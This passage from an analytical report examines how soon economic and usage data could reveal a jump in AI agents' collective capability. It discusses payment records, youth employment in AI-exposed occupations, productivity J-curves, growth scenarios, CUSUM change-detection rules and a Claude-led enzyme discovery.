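Experiments avoid many of these problems because the researchers know who every agent is and what its owner wants. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold employees' belongings on the company's Slack, and nobody could intervene once trading began. Anthropic followed it with *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Claude agents then negotiated with one another to get each person a book they would enjoy.

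Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one their agent would have given. The two rankings agreed on which book was better in 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agents still lacked much information about the people they represented. The market fell short mainly because of this missing information, not because the agents traded badly.

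Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. Project Swap could show this because the goods, the buyers and the prices stayed the same. Payment records can't, because all three change along with the models.

The experiment had low stakes, and its participants were Anthropic employees whose agents all ran on Claude, so the results may not carry over to markets where agents from rival companies have reasons to deceive each other. It also tested how well agents represent people, not whether a group of agents can do what none of them could do alone. A useful comparison would be a single agent that read all the conversations and assigned the books itself. If it matched people to books as well as the market did, the trading would not have improved the matches.

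### Timeliness, noise and coverage

Anyone can see an x402 payment within minutes, so the raw data are available as quickly as any signal in this report. Interpreting the payments takes longer. Ling and colleagues published in July 2026, about a month after their data ended, and a new kind of artificial payment could require a new method.

The daily series that Ling and colleagues analysed is extremely noisy, and nearly all of its largest movements came from individual operators starting or stopping a campaign. On 9 June 2026, one payer and one payee raised the daily count by about 395,000, compared with an average of 145,500 a day for the first half of the year. The largest sustained fall began on 1 January, the day the main facilitator introduced a fee. The much smaller flow to catalogued sellers is harder to inflate by accident, but it is only $32,900 a month, so a single customer could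 double it.

Coverage is poor even for payments on blockchains. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) describes a month of x402 activity on a blockchain that neither TRM Labs nor Ling and colleagues included. Card purchases are missing altogether, and these probably include most of the flights, subscriptions and goods that agents buy for people. Visa and other card networks could publish monthly counts of purchases that agents start, broken down by type of seller. These counts would still miss companies whose agents work together every day under a contract, since one monthly invoice is simpler than a payment for each request.

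## Do employment and productivity statistics arrive early enough?

If AI can do a large part of people's paid work, employers should eventually hire fewer people for that work, or the economy should produce more with the same number of workers. Official statistics can reflect the work of any AI system, whichever company made it and even if nobody logged its use. But they also reflect everything else in the economy, and some are published only once a year.

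In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched three public dashboards to show AI's economic effects sooner. Its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, said, "We cannot afford to rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators of AI's effects." The Canaries Dashboard tracks employment, the Takeoff Tracker looks for signs of explosive economic growth, and the Adoption Monitor collects surveys of AI use.

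### Young workers in exposed occupations

The employment data come from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ about one in six US workers. The dashboard follows about 25,000 firms with five years of continuous ADP records, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). In November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, these firms employed 4.6 million people whose occupations the Lab could identify. The Lab ranks more than 730 occupations by theoretical exposure to AI, divides them into five groups, and tracks monthly employment in each group by age.

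Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has grown by 1.1% a year since ChatGPT's release, against 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen by 3.8% a year in exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. That age group made up only 7.4% of the sample, so even a large change in its employment barely affects the total.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, calculate how far young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three:

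shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, possibly because AI replaces the textbook knowledge that beginners have more easily than it replaces knowledge gained from experience.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Changes in hiring affect the size of a workforce slowly. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 junior employees leave or move up each year, and the company normally replaces them all. If AI lets the company hire 26 instead, its junior employment falls by 4% in a year. Even if the company suddenly stopped hiring juniors, it would still have about half of them two years later. The hiring rate is therefore a better early signal than employment, because after a sudden jump in capability it would drop as soon as employers reacted, while employment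 would fall gradually.

The Lab also used data from the Anthropic Economic Index to group occupations by how people use Claude in them. Young workers' employment fell, or grew less, where automation made up a larger share of use. The share of augmentation had no clear relationship with employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested automation, augmentation and total use together, a one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for ages 22 to 25. The same increase in augmentation was associated with growth about 2 points higher for ages 41 to 49.

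We would expect this if AI did beginners' tasks and made experienced workers more productive. But the work that is easiest to hand to Claude may also be routine work that companies were already cutting. The automation measure also depends on Anthropic's classifier, which may mislabel the separate steps of an agent's task.

### Interest rates, overhiring and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal, and test several other explanations. This table compares employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published standard errors.

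| Adjusted for | Difference in growth, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so higher borrowing costs could have reduced hiring at about the same time. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for interest rates barely changes the results. However, the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods, and the 2022 increases may have affected office work differently.

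Companies may also have hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. Overhiring doesn't easily explain the other 17 points, or why the decline continued into 2026. The decline is almost the same when computer occupations are left out, so it isn't limited to technology companies.

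Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation, since adjusting for it halves the estimate. Pandemic disruption to schools and universities may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt employment in jobs that require degrees. But AI may be best at the knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The data can't separate these explanations, because the occupations exposed to AI overlap so much with those that employ many graduates. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation.

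The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. Young people whom ADP's established clients didn't hire may also have found similar jobs elsewhere.

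Other studies have found mixed results. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly government survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. But young people who take jobs outside their field don't count as unemployed, so hiring in exposed occupations could still have fallen.

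The Lab's own review of the research includes a Danish study that fits the AI explanation less well. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but no relationship with whether employers encouraged the use of AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work, and the Budget Lab at Yale finds little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, however, found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't.

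AI probably explains some of the decline in hiring, but nobody has shown how much. Even if AI explained all of it, the decline would measure employers' decisions rather than what AI can do. A company may stop hiring juniors because it expects agents to improve, or keep hiring juniors even though its agents could already do the work.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The Takeoff Tracker follows the whole economy. It builds on a 2021 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus asked whether AI and information technology would bring about an "economic singularity", after which growth would keep getting faster. Ordinarily, buying more machines has diminishing benefits because people have to work with them, and the supply of people grows slowly. If machines could do all the work, output would be proportional to the stock of capital, meaning machines, buildings and software:

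growth rate = share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose an economy reinvests 20% of its output, and each year a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output and 5% of the capital wears out. The economy grows by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 5% a year. If better technology doubles the output from each dollar of capital, growth rises to 15%, and every further improvement raises it more.

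Nordhaus proposed six tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses three of them and gives reasons for omitting the others.

| Nordhaus's test | Why it matters | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | Machines add output without adding working hours | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Income goes to the owners of machines instead of to workers | Rising, as it has for a long time |
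| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | AI needs chips, computers and software | Rising on several measures |
| Capital can easily replace labour | A shortage of workers no longer limits growth | Omitted: timely estimates are hard to maintain |
| Capital grows faster than output | Automation needs a lot of capital | Omitted: the ratio could eventually fall |
| More productivity growth escapes official accounts | New technology brings benefits that the accounts miss | Omitted: no regular data |

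The Lab added other series, such as output growth, real interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. As of May 2026, it classed seven as neutral, three as mild evidence of a takeoff and two as strong evidence. It saw no decisive evidence overall.

For each series, the Lab estimates the trend up to 2019, then simulates the values that would be likely if the series had stayed around its 2010 level. A current value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong evidence. A series that has climbed steadily since the 1990s can therefore count as strong evidence even if it hasn't accelerated recently and AI has had no effect on it. The two series rated as strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in fixed assets, are both continuing old trends.

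Even if nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone should put about 20% of the 12 series, or two or three, past the 80% mark and into the top two categories. Five have passed it, which is only weak evidence of a change, especially because several of them measure related things.

Real interest rates, unusually, could rise before AI transforms the economy. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. The ten-year rate is high but within its historical range. A rise could reflect investors' beliefs about AI, which may be wrong, or something else, such as government borrowing.

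### Investment and adoption

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note from July 2026, Soto, Thieu and Allen organise public data in the order they expect AI's effects to appear: capabilities improve and costs fall, then companies invest and adopt AI, and finally productivity and employment change. They conclude that the economy is still in a "buildout phase". Productivity has grown faster in industries with high exposure to AI, but the differences between industries have been fairly stable. A widening gap would be one sign of a broader change.

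Investment data give an earlier signal than the other economic series. Companies build data centres before filling them with computers, so construction spending is a leading indicator of how much computing power they expect to need, though not of what AI will be able to do. Investment can also distort the output data. AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to US growth in 2025 and early 2026, but building a data centre adds to output regardless of how capable its models turn out to be. Imported equipment complicates this further, because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate domestic output.

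Soto and colleagues measure adoption with the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks US firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In late 2025, 18% of firms said they had, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*). Both figures are upper limits on how much work AI does at these firms, since most adopters use it for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people use AI for about 10% of the work it applies to.

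A firm gives the same answer to the Census Bureau's survey whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or a hundred agents run its accounts department. The survey is therefore good at detecting the spread of AI to new firms but poor at detecting how their use of it changes afterwards. Also asking whether AI completes any tasks without a person would make the survey much more useful for tracking agents.

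### Why productivity can fall before it rises

New technology may even make productivity look worse at first. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the "productivity J-curve" in 2021. To benefit from a technology such as electricity or AI, companies have to redesign their work, retrain staff and develop new procedures. Official statistics count the hours people spend on these changes but mostly omit the value of what they create.

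Productivity statistics can understate the gains from AI while a company reorganises to use it, then exaggerate how quickly those gains arrived. Suppose a company has 100 employees and produces $10 million of services a year. Ten employees spend a year reorganising its work around AI agents, so output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the company has built something valuable. The next year, all 100 employees do ordinary work and output reaches $12 million. Measured productivity rises by a third that year, although it is only 20% above its original level.

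The "meta-work" that Anthropic's employees do to organise their agents is an example of this kind of investment. If companies everywhere are doing similar work, flat productivity could hide a lot of progress. But productivity would also be flat if AI weren't very useful. To tell these two cases apart, statisticians could survey how many hours companies spend reorganising around AI. If those hours were high and then fell without any gain in productivity, the J-curve would be a poor explanation for the flat productivity.

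Brynjolfsson thinks the productivity gains have begun. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* quotes him as describing a transition from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". His lab's Takeoff Tracker doesn't yet support this, since neither of its measures of productivity growth has moved clearly away from recent levels.

Even after AI raises productivity, statisticians may struggle to measure the gains. In many services, they infer output from revenue. If AI halves the price of a translation and customers order twice as many, revenue stays the same. If statisticians miss the fall in price, they will record no increase in output even though it doubled.

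### The US economy in 2030, with and without AI

Korinek and colleagues, who include economists at Anthropic, modelled three paths for the US economy from mid-2026. The dollar figures in this table come from Brown (2026), *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, and the rest comes from the paper by Korinek and colleagues.

| January 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
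|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual output, trillions | $33.56 | $34.10 | $36.34 | $44.44 |
| Output compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Share of tasks that AI affects | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The extreme scenario would be obvious by 2030 even without careful statistics. The modest scenario adds over half a trillion dollars to annual output, but it might be impossible to detect because it raises annual growth by only 0.4 percentage points. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis eventually revises its first estimate of a quarter's annualised growth by an average of more than one percentage point, up or down.

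Averaging over several years reduces this problem, but the first column of the table is still a guess, because nobody can observe the economy without AI. If growth without AI were 2.4% a year instead of 2.0%, output would be about 1.6% higher after four years (1.004⁴ ≈ 1.016). To attribute a gain of that size to AI, an observer would have to know the economy's normal growth rate to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

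Unemployment is no better as an early signal. The modest scenario raises it by 0.1 points by 2030, but Fortune put the actual rate at 4.2% in June 2026, 0.4 points above the level the model treats as normal. The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises, so real data would be noisier than its smooth curves. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says AI's effect in the modest scenario is hard to see in macroeconomic data.

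A larger effect would be easier to detect but would not show how capable AI had become. In the model, the share of tasks that AI affects is the share it can be applied to, multiplied by the share of those tasks for which people use it. That is 30% × 40% = 12% in the substantial scenario and 50% × 60% = 30% in the extreme one. If AI reached the extreme scenario's capability but people used it for only 24% of the tasks it could be applied to, it would affect 12% of all tasks. The economy could then look much as it does in the substantial scenario, even though AI could be applied to 50% of tasks rather than 30%.

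The small effects in today's employment and productivity statistics aren't very reassuring, because nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. As Korinek and colleagues point out, such effects fit either a modest scenario or the very beginning of an extreme one.

### Timeliness, noise and coverage

The Canaries Dashboard is updated monthly, which is fast for an employment statistic, and the Census Bureau's survey is faster still. The American Community Survey is much slower, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their comparison in August 2026, its data ended in 2024. But the delay before employers respond matters more than the delay in publication. The Lab reports that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, and that earlier declines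 probably had other causes. Employment data may arrive soon enough to help governments support young workers, but they arrive too late to reveal a new capability.

Monthly figures also move for no obvious reason. ADP Research reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, gives a fall of 3.0% for July. If these figures were read as a measure of capability, they would imply that AI got worse between June and July. The 34 consecutive months of decline are much better evidence of a trend than any single month, but establishing a trend takes a long time.

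Economy-wide statistics have the broadest coverage of any signal here, since they can reflect work by private systems that no provider, marketplace or public ledger records. They can't show whether one agent or a group did the work. The payroll sample also includes only firms with at least five years of ADP records, so it leaves out new companies that rely on agents from the start, where groups of agents might replace staff soonest. If a startup with five employees and hundreds of agents took over the work of an accounting firm, the dashboard could record the accountants' lost jobs, if their firm was in the sample and stayed in business, but it would not include the startup.

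## How soon could a real jump be told from noise?

Suppose that a new orchestrator suddenly lets groups of agents finish jobs that they used to fail. The time before an outsider could learn this from economic data has four parts:

total delay = adoption + collection + publication + confirmation

People have to start giving agents those jobs, and someone has to collect and publish data that include them. Then enough data have to accumulate to make chance an unlikely explanation.

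Outsiders waited four months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 for Economic Index data on the model. Anthropic began its next sample on 5 February, about ten weeks after the release. Sampling took one week, and analysis and publication took nearly six. Anthropic also published a report on 15 January, but it used data from just before the release.

Confirming a jump would have taken even longer. The February sample coincided with the release of Opus 4.6, so even a dramatic change could have come from either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. Anthropic then replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling, so only one sample after the release of Opus 4.5 used the old method.

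Slow adoption of a new model delays the change in the overall success rate and makes it smaller. Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus models served 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. If a new Opus model succeeded ten percentage points more often than its predecessor, the overall success rate would rise by about five points in Claude Code and one point in chat and Cowork. Publishing success rates separately for each model would avoid this dilution.

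### The cumulative-sum rule

Engineers in quality control have a similar problem when they need to notice that a machine has drifted out of adjustment. One of their standard tools is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The observer first standardises the series by subtracting its normal average and dividing by its normal standard deviation, so that a reading of 1 is one standard deviation above normal. After each new reading *x*(*t*), they update a running total:

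S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, *h*. Subtracting *k* each time keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up, and S can't fall below zero, so a quiet year doesn't offset a later rise. With *k* = 0.5, readings of 1.6, 0.4 and 1.9, none of them remarkable alone, take S from 0 to 1.1, then 1.0, then 2.4, which begins to look like a change.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting *k* to half the shift the observer wants to detect, because this gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms. A *k* of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation. After such a shift, S grows by an average of 0.5 per reading, so it should reach a threshold of 5 in about ten readings. A standard table from the software company SAS gives 10.4. False alarms come every 931 readings on average. Textbooks often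 give 465 for these settings, but that figure is for a two-sided version, which also detects falls and so has twice as many false alarms.

Ten readings take ten weeks with weekly data, ten months with monthly data and two and a half years with quarterly data. False alarms would come about every 18, 78 and 233 years, respectively. One every 233 years is rarer than anyone needs, so an observer with quarterly data should accept more false alarms in return for earlier detection.

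This table compares four ways of collecting the same data, with *k* and *h* chosen from the SAS table to give a false alarm about once every 20 years. It assumes that the noise is independent from week to week and that a jump of one weekly standard deviation happens at the start of a period.

| Data collected | Size of the jump, in standard deviations of the published figure | Average time to detect it | Average time between false alarms |
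|---|---|---|---|
| A figure for every week | 1.0 | 10 weeks | 18 years |
| Monthly average of all weeks | 2.1 | 11 weeks | 22 years |
| Quarterly average of all weeks | 3.6 | 14 weeks | 17 years |
| One week in each quarter | 1.0 | 18 months | 19 years |

Averaging four weeks halves the noise, so a monthly figure is nearly as useful as weekly ones. Sampling one week per quarter is much worse because it discards twelve of the thirteen weeks. The Economic Index used to work roughly this way, so Anthropic's move to continuous sampling improves detection considerably.

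The size of the jump matters even more. With weekly data and the usual settings (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5), a jump of three standard deviations takes less than three weeks to confirm, but a jump of half a standard deviation takes 38. A six-week publication delay would be the longest part of the wait for the large jump but would add little to the wait for the small one. For a jump of one standard deviation, confirmation and publication together take about 16 weeks, plus the time people need to adopt the new ability.

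### Why real data are harder

The rule assumes that the series would stay level without a jump, but most measures of AI activity are growing. If a series rises steadily by a tenth of a standard deviation each week, S passes 5 in week 15 even with no jump or noise. The observer can instead compare each reading with a forecast of normal growth, but a forecast that is consistently too low will eventually cause a false alarm.

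Each reading also tends to resemble the one before it. This pattern, called positive autocorrelation, usually makes false alarms more frequent. In its February sample, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. Suppose publicity has raised newer users' share of conversations to 70%, and it then falls back to 50%. The measured success rate rises by one point and may stay there for months, although Claude hasn't changed. The CUSUM rule would count each of those weeks as new evidence, even though the same change in the mix of users caused all of them.

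*Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) describes two common remedies for autocorrelation. An observer can keep the original series and use a model of the autocorrelation to adjust the alarm limits, but then the standard tables of detection times no longer apply. The observer can instead forecast each reading from earlier ones and monitor the forecast errors, which should be independent if the model is right. But the forecasts adapt to the jump. If 80% of each week's deviation carries over to the next, the first forecast after a jump is wrong by the full size of the jump, and later forecasts are wrong by only a fifth of it.

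The forecast errors also vary less than the original series, so a jump of one standard deviation in the series becomes a lasting shift of about a third of a standard deviation in the errors. According to the SAS table, the usual settings need 38 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation and 142 to detect a shift of a quarter. Detection could therefore take a year or more instead of ten weeks.

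A short history causes a different problem, because the observer has to estimate the normal level from few readings. The average of 16 independent readings has a standard error of a quarter of a standard deviation. There is about a one-in-six chance that the estimate is too low by at least that much. Ordinary readings then look high, and false alarms come at least once every 142 readings instead of once every 931. With only four readings, there is the same chance that the estimate is at least half a standard deviation too low, which brings a false alarm at least once every 38 readings. The Economic Index had about four samples when Opus 4.5 came out.

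A longer history of readings helps, but the benefit grows slowly. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) shows that errors in the baseline still matter substantially with 1,000 past readings. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 groups of baseline measurements for its own chart when the user needs a firm guarantee about false alarms. At one group per quarter, collecting 100 groups would take 25 years.

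Gandy and Kvaløy draw many artificial histories from the past data to see how wrong the baseline could be, then raise the threshold accordingly. The observer can then be, say, 90% confident that false alarms will be no more frequent than intended, with a modest extra delay. This is better than adjusting the threshold to get the right *average* time between false alarms, because a few baselines that are much too high can produce almost no alarms and pull the average up. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) points out that early false alarms can then become more likely even while the average improves.

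Changes in definitions are harder to handle statistically, because they produce the same kind of lasting shift that the rule is meant to detect. If a new classifier counts more conversations as automation, the automation share rises on the day the classifier is introduced and stays higher. Starting a new baseline avoids the false alarm but discards the earlier data. Labelling the same conversations with both the old and new classifiers for a few weeks would show how much to adjust the old series, because ordinary fluctuations affect both sets of labels and largely cancel out when the two are compared.

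### How much does combining signals help?

An observer could try to reduce noise by averaging several signals. If *n* signals are equally noisy and each pair has a correlation of *r*, then

variance of the average = variance of one signal × (r + (1 − r) / n)

With four signals and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the average has 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 62.5% of the variance of a single signal. This table shows how that affects detection if a jump raises every signal by one standard deviation and the observer uses the usual settings. The last two detection times are approximate.

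| Number of signals | Correlation | Variance that remains | Readings needed to detect the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100% | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 25% | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50.5% | 6 |

Four independent signals would be much better than a hundred that share half their noise, but many AI signals share causes. When a developer launches a model, people try it out of curiosity, which can increase conversations, tokens and code changes together, whether or not the model is better. A price cut encourages businesses to run more agents and buy more access to models, which can raise both token counts and payments on public ledgers. Holidays reduce office work and coursework in the same week.

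The correlation is therefore likely to be highest around launches and price cuts, when an observer most needs independent evidence. If token volume, software downloads and agents' payments all rise after a price cut, a composite of the three will wrongly look like strong evidence of a jump in capability. Adding a fourth measure of activity would make the false signal more convincing.

Adding a signal with different sources of error would help more. The Remote Labor Index uses the same projects every time, so holidays and surges of curiosity shouldn't affect its automation rate. But its sampling error is over two percentage points for the best agent, and new results are infrequent. Knowing when a change began would also help rule out explanations. For example, if usage began to rise a week before a price cut, the cut didn't start the rise. In simulations, Larsen and colleagues found that a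 method using a moving window of recent data detected shifts about as quickly as CUSUM, but was more likely to identify the right starting point.

Averaging can also hide a jump that affects only one signal. Suppose agents suddenly get better at hiring one another, which raises payments between agents by one standard deviation but leaves three other signals unchanged. The average of the four rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, or about a third of the average's own, smaller standard deviation. Detecting that rise would take at least 38 readings, compared with ten from the payments alone. Watching each signal separately avoids the problem, but four weekly series would together give a false alarm about every four and a half years instead of every 18.

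### What business-cycle forecasting has achieved

Economists have spent decades combining imperfect signals to predict recessions. The simplest method is a composite index. The Conference Board's Leading Economic Index, for example, combines ten US series, including building permits, new claims for unemployment insurance and share prices. The Conference Board scales the monthly changes so that the most volatile series don't dominate, then adds them up.

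A dynamic factor model instead treats each series as the sum of a shared movement and its own noise:

signal = sensitivity × common factor + individual noise

The common factor also depends on its own past values. The model estimates how closely each series follows the factor, gives less weight to noisy series, and can update its estimate whenever a new figure arrives. That would suit AI data, since some series appear daily and others a few times a year. But the model doesn't show what the common factor is. If all the series respond to the price of running agents, the estimated factor may accurately track the effect of prices instead of capability.

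Both methods have failed in practice. The Leading Economic Index signalled a US recession in 2022 and kept falling throughout 2023, but no recession followed. An index that the economists James Stock and Mark Watson developed in the late 1980s gave little warning of the recession that began in July 1990. It relied heavily on gaps between interest rates, which had been informative before earlier recessions but were much less so before the 1990 one.

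An indicator's past performance can also look better than it was. In 1991 Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested the official US leading index using only the figures available when each forecast would have been made. The forecasts were considerably worse than those based on the revised index. Statistical agencies correct their data and sometimes change an index's components after it performs poorly, so the revised index benefits from hindsight.

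These forecasters had about a dozen US recessions since 1945 to learn from. But nobody has a list of confirmed jumps in the collective capability of AI agents, so nobody can estimate which signals respond to such jumps or how quickly. Giving the signals equal weights, fixed in advance, would be more defensible than choosing weights to make a chart of the past two years look right.

AI providers could create some of the missing evidence. Before releasing a feature for coordinating agents, a provider could measure the feature's effect on a fixed set of jobs. After the release, it could record how long each public signal took to change. A few such releases would be a small sample, but each would involve a known change in what groups of agents could do.

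### A jump or faster growth?

CUSUM is designed to detect a lasting shift in the level of a series. Tomašev and colleagues also want monitors to detect a higher growth rate, which takes longer to tell from noise. Suppose the number of jobs agents complete each month normally grows by 5% a month. A sudden jump might add 50% in one month, after which growth returns to 5%. If growth instead rises to 8% a month, the monthly number takes over 14 months to get 50% above the old trend. After two months it is only 6% above, which is easy to miss if monthly noise is around 10%.

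The observer could estimate the new growth rate by fitting a line to the logarithm of the monthly totals. With *n* months of data and independent noise,

standard error of the growth rate ≈ monthly noise × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

With 10% noise, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points after six months, so a rise from 5% to 8% could easily be chance. After a year, the standard error is about 0.8 points, and the difference is fairly clear. Doubling the length of the record cuts the error by almost two-thirds, but the extra months of data can't be collected any faster.

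Slow adoption can also make a jump look like faster growth. A new orchestrator might improve a network's abilities overnight while its users take five months to bring it harder jobs. Completed work would then grow unusually fast for five months before returning to its earlier growth rate. If the eventual gain is one standard deviation and builds up evenly over those months, CUSUM takes roughly twice as long to detect it as it would if the whole gain came at once. Until growth slows again, no one can tell from usage data alone whether the network improved once or is still improving. Someone could find out sooner by giving the network the same set of jobs every month, because after a single improvement its success rate would rise once and then level off.

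### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. This table uses monthly data with *k* = 0.5 and a jump of one standard deviation. The last column assumes that a real jump happens every five years on average.

| Threshold *h* | Average time to detect a jump | Average time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 months | 3.2 years | 39% |
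| 3 | 6.4 months | 9.8 years | 66% |
| 4 | 8.4 months | 28 years | 85% |
| 5 | 10.4 months | 78 years | 94% |
| 6 | 12.4 months | 213 years | 98% |

Raising the threshold by one adds about two months to the delay and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. Going from 2 to 3 might be worth the extra delay, but going from 5 to 6 almost certainly isn't, since at 5 false alarms already come only every 78 years, while real jumps come every five.

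The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If someone spends a week checking prices, looking for changes in definitions and rerunning a sample of jobs with a single agent, a false alarm every three years is acceptable. A government that planned to restrict the use of agents would want much stronger evidence. The same series could have two thresholds, with an investigation starting at 2 and a more disruptive response at 5. The investigation could then find direct evidence months before the series reached the higher threshold.

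Watching more series also produces more false alarms. Somebody who watched 20 independent monthly series with a threshold of 2 would get a false alarm about every two months, and would probably soon stop investigating them. They should choose a threshold that keeps false alarms rare across the whole collection, and choose it before seeing the data, because anyone who tries enough series and thresholds afterwards will find a combination that appears to show a jump.

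## Which capabilities would these signals miss?

A detection rule can catch a jump in capability only if the jump affects the data series the rule tracks. Some capabilities would not affect any of the series in the earlier sections, either because nobody yet pays for what they produce or because the people using them keep the work private.

### A discovery with no buyer

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. In a single brief, researchers asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they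 went. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

An agent found the enzyme system during a side investigation. While reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, looked for anything similar among known systems and in published papers, and wrote up the find for people to review. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but nobody knows yet what the new system does.

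The search would barely show up in economic data. It used 215.6 million tokens, which would cost about $5,400 at a hypothetical price of $25 per million. No client commissioned the work, and no agent had to pay another for help. Anthropic's usage index covers its customers' traffic, so it would not include the company's own research. Even if it did, the classifier would have matched each step to an existing occupational task, such as analysing genetic data. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a similar problem in biology in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Standard software for searching DNA databases sorts its finds by features that researchers chose in advance, so it misses anomalies that lack those features.

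A market for a discovery may appear much later, or never. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how Taq polymerase, an enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring, became the basis of a standard method for copying DNA. Researchers first reported CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but regulators did not approve the first medicine based on CRISPR until 2023. The eventual use of the enzyme system that Anthropic reports is uncertain, as Bassi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*.

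### How much did people guide the search?

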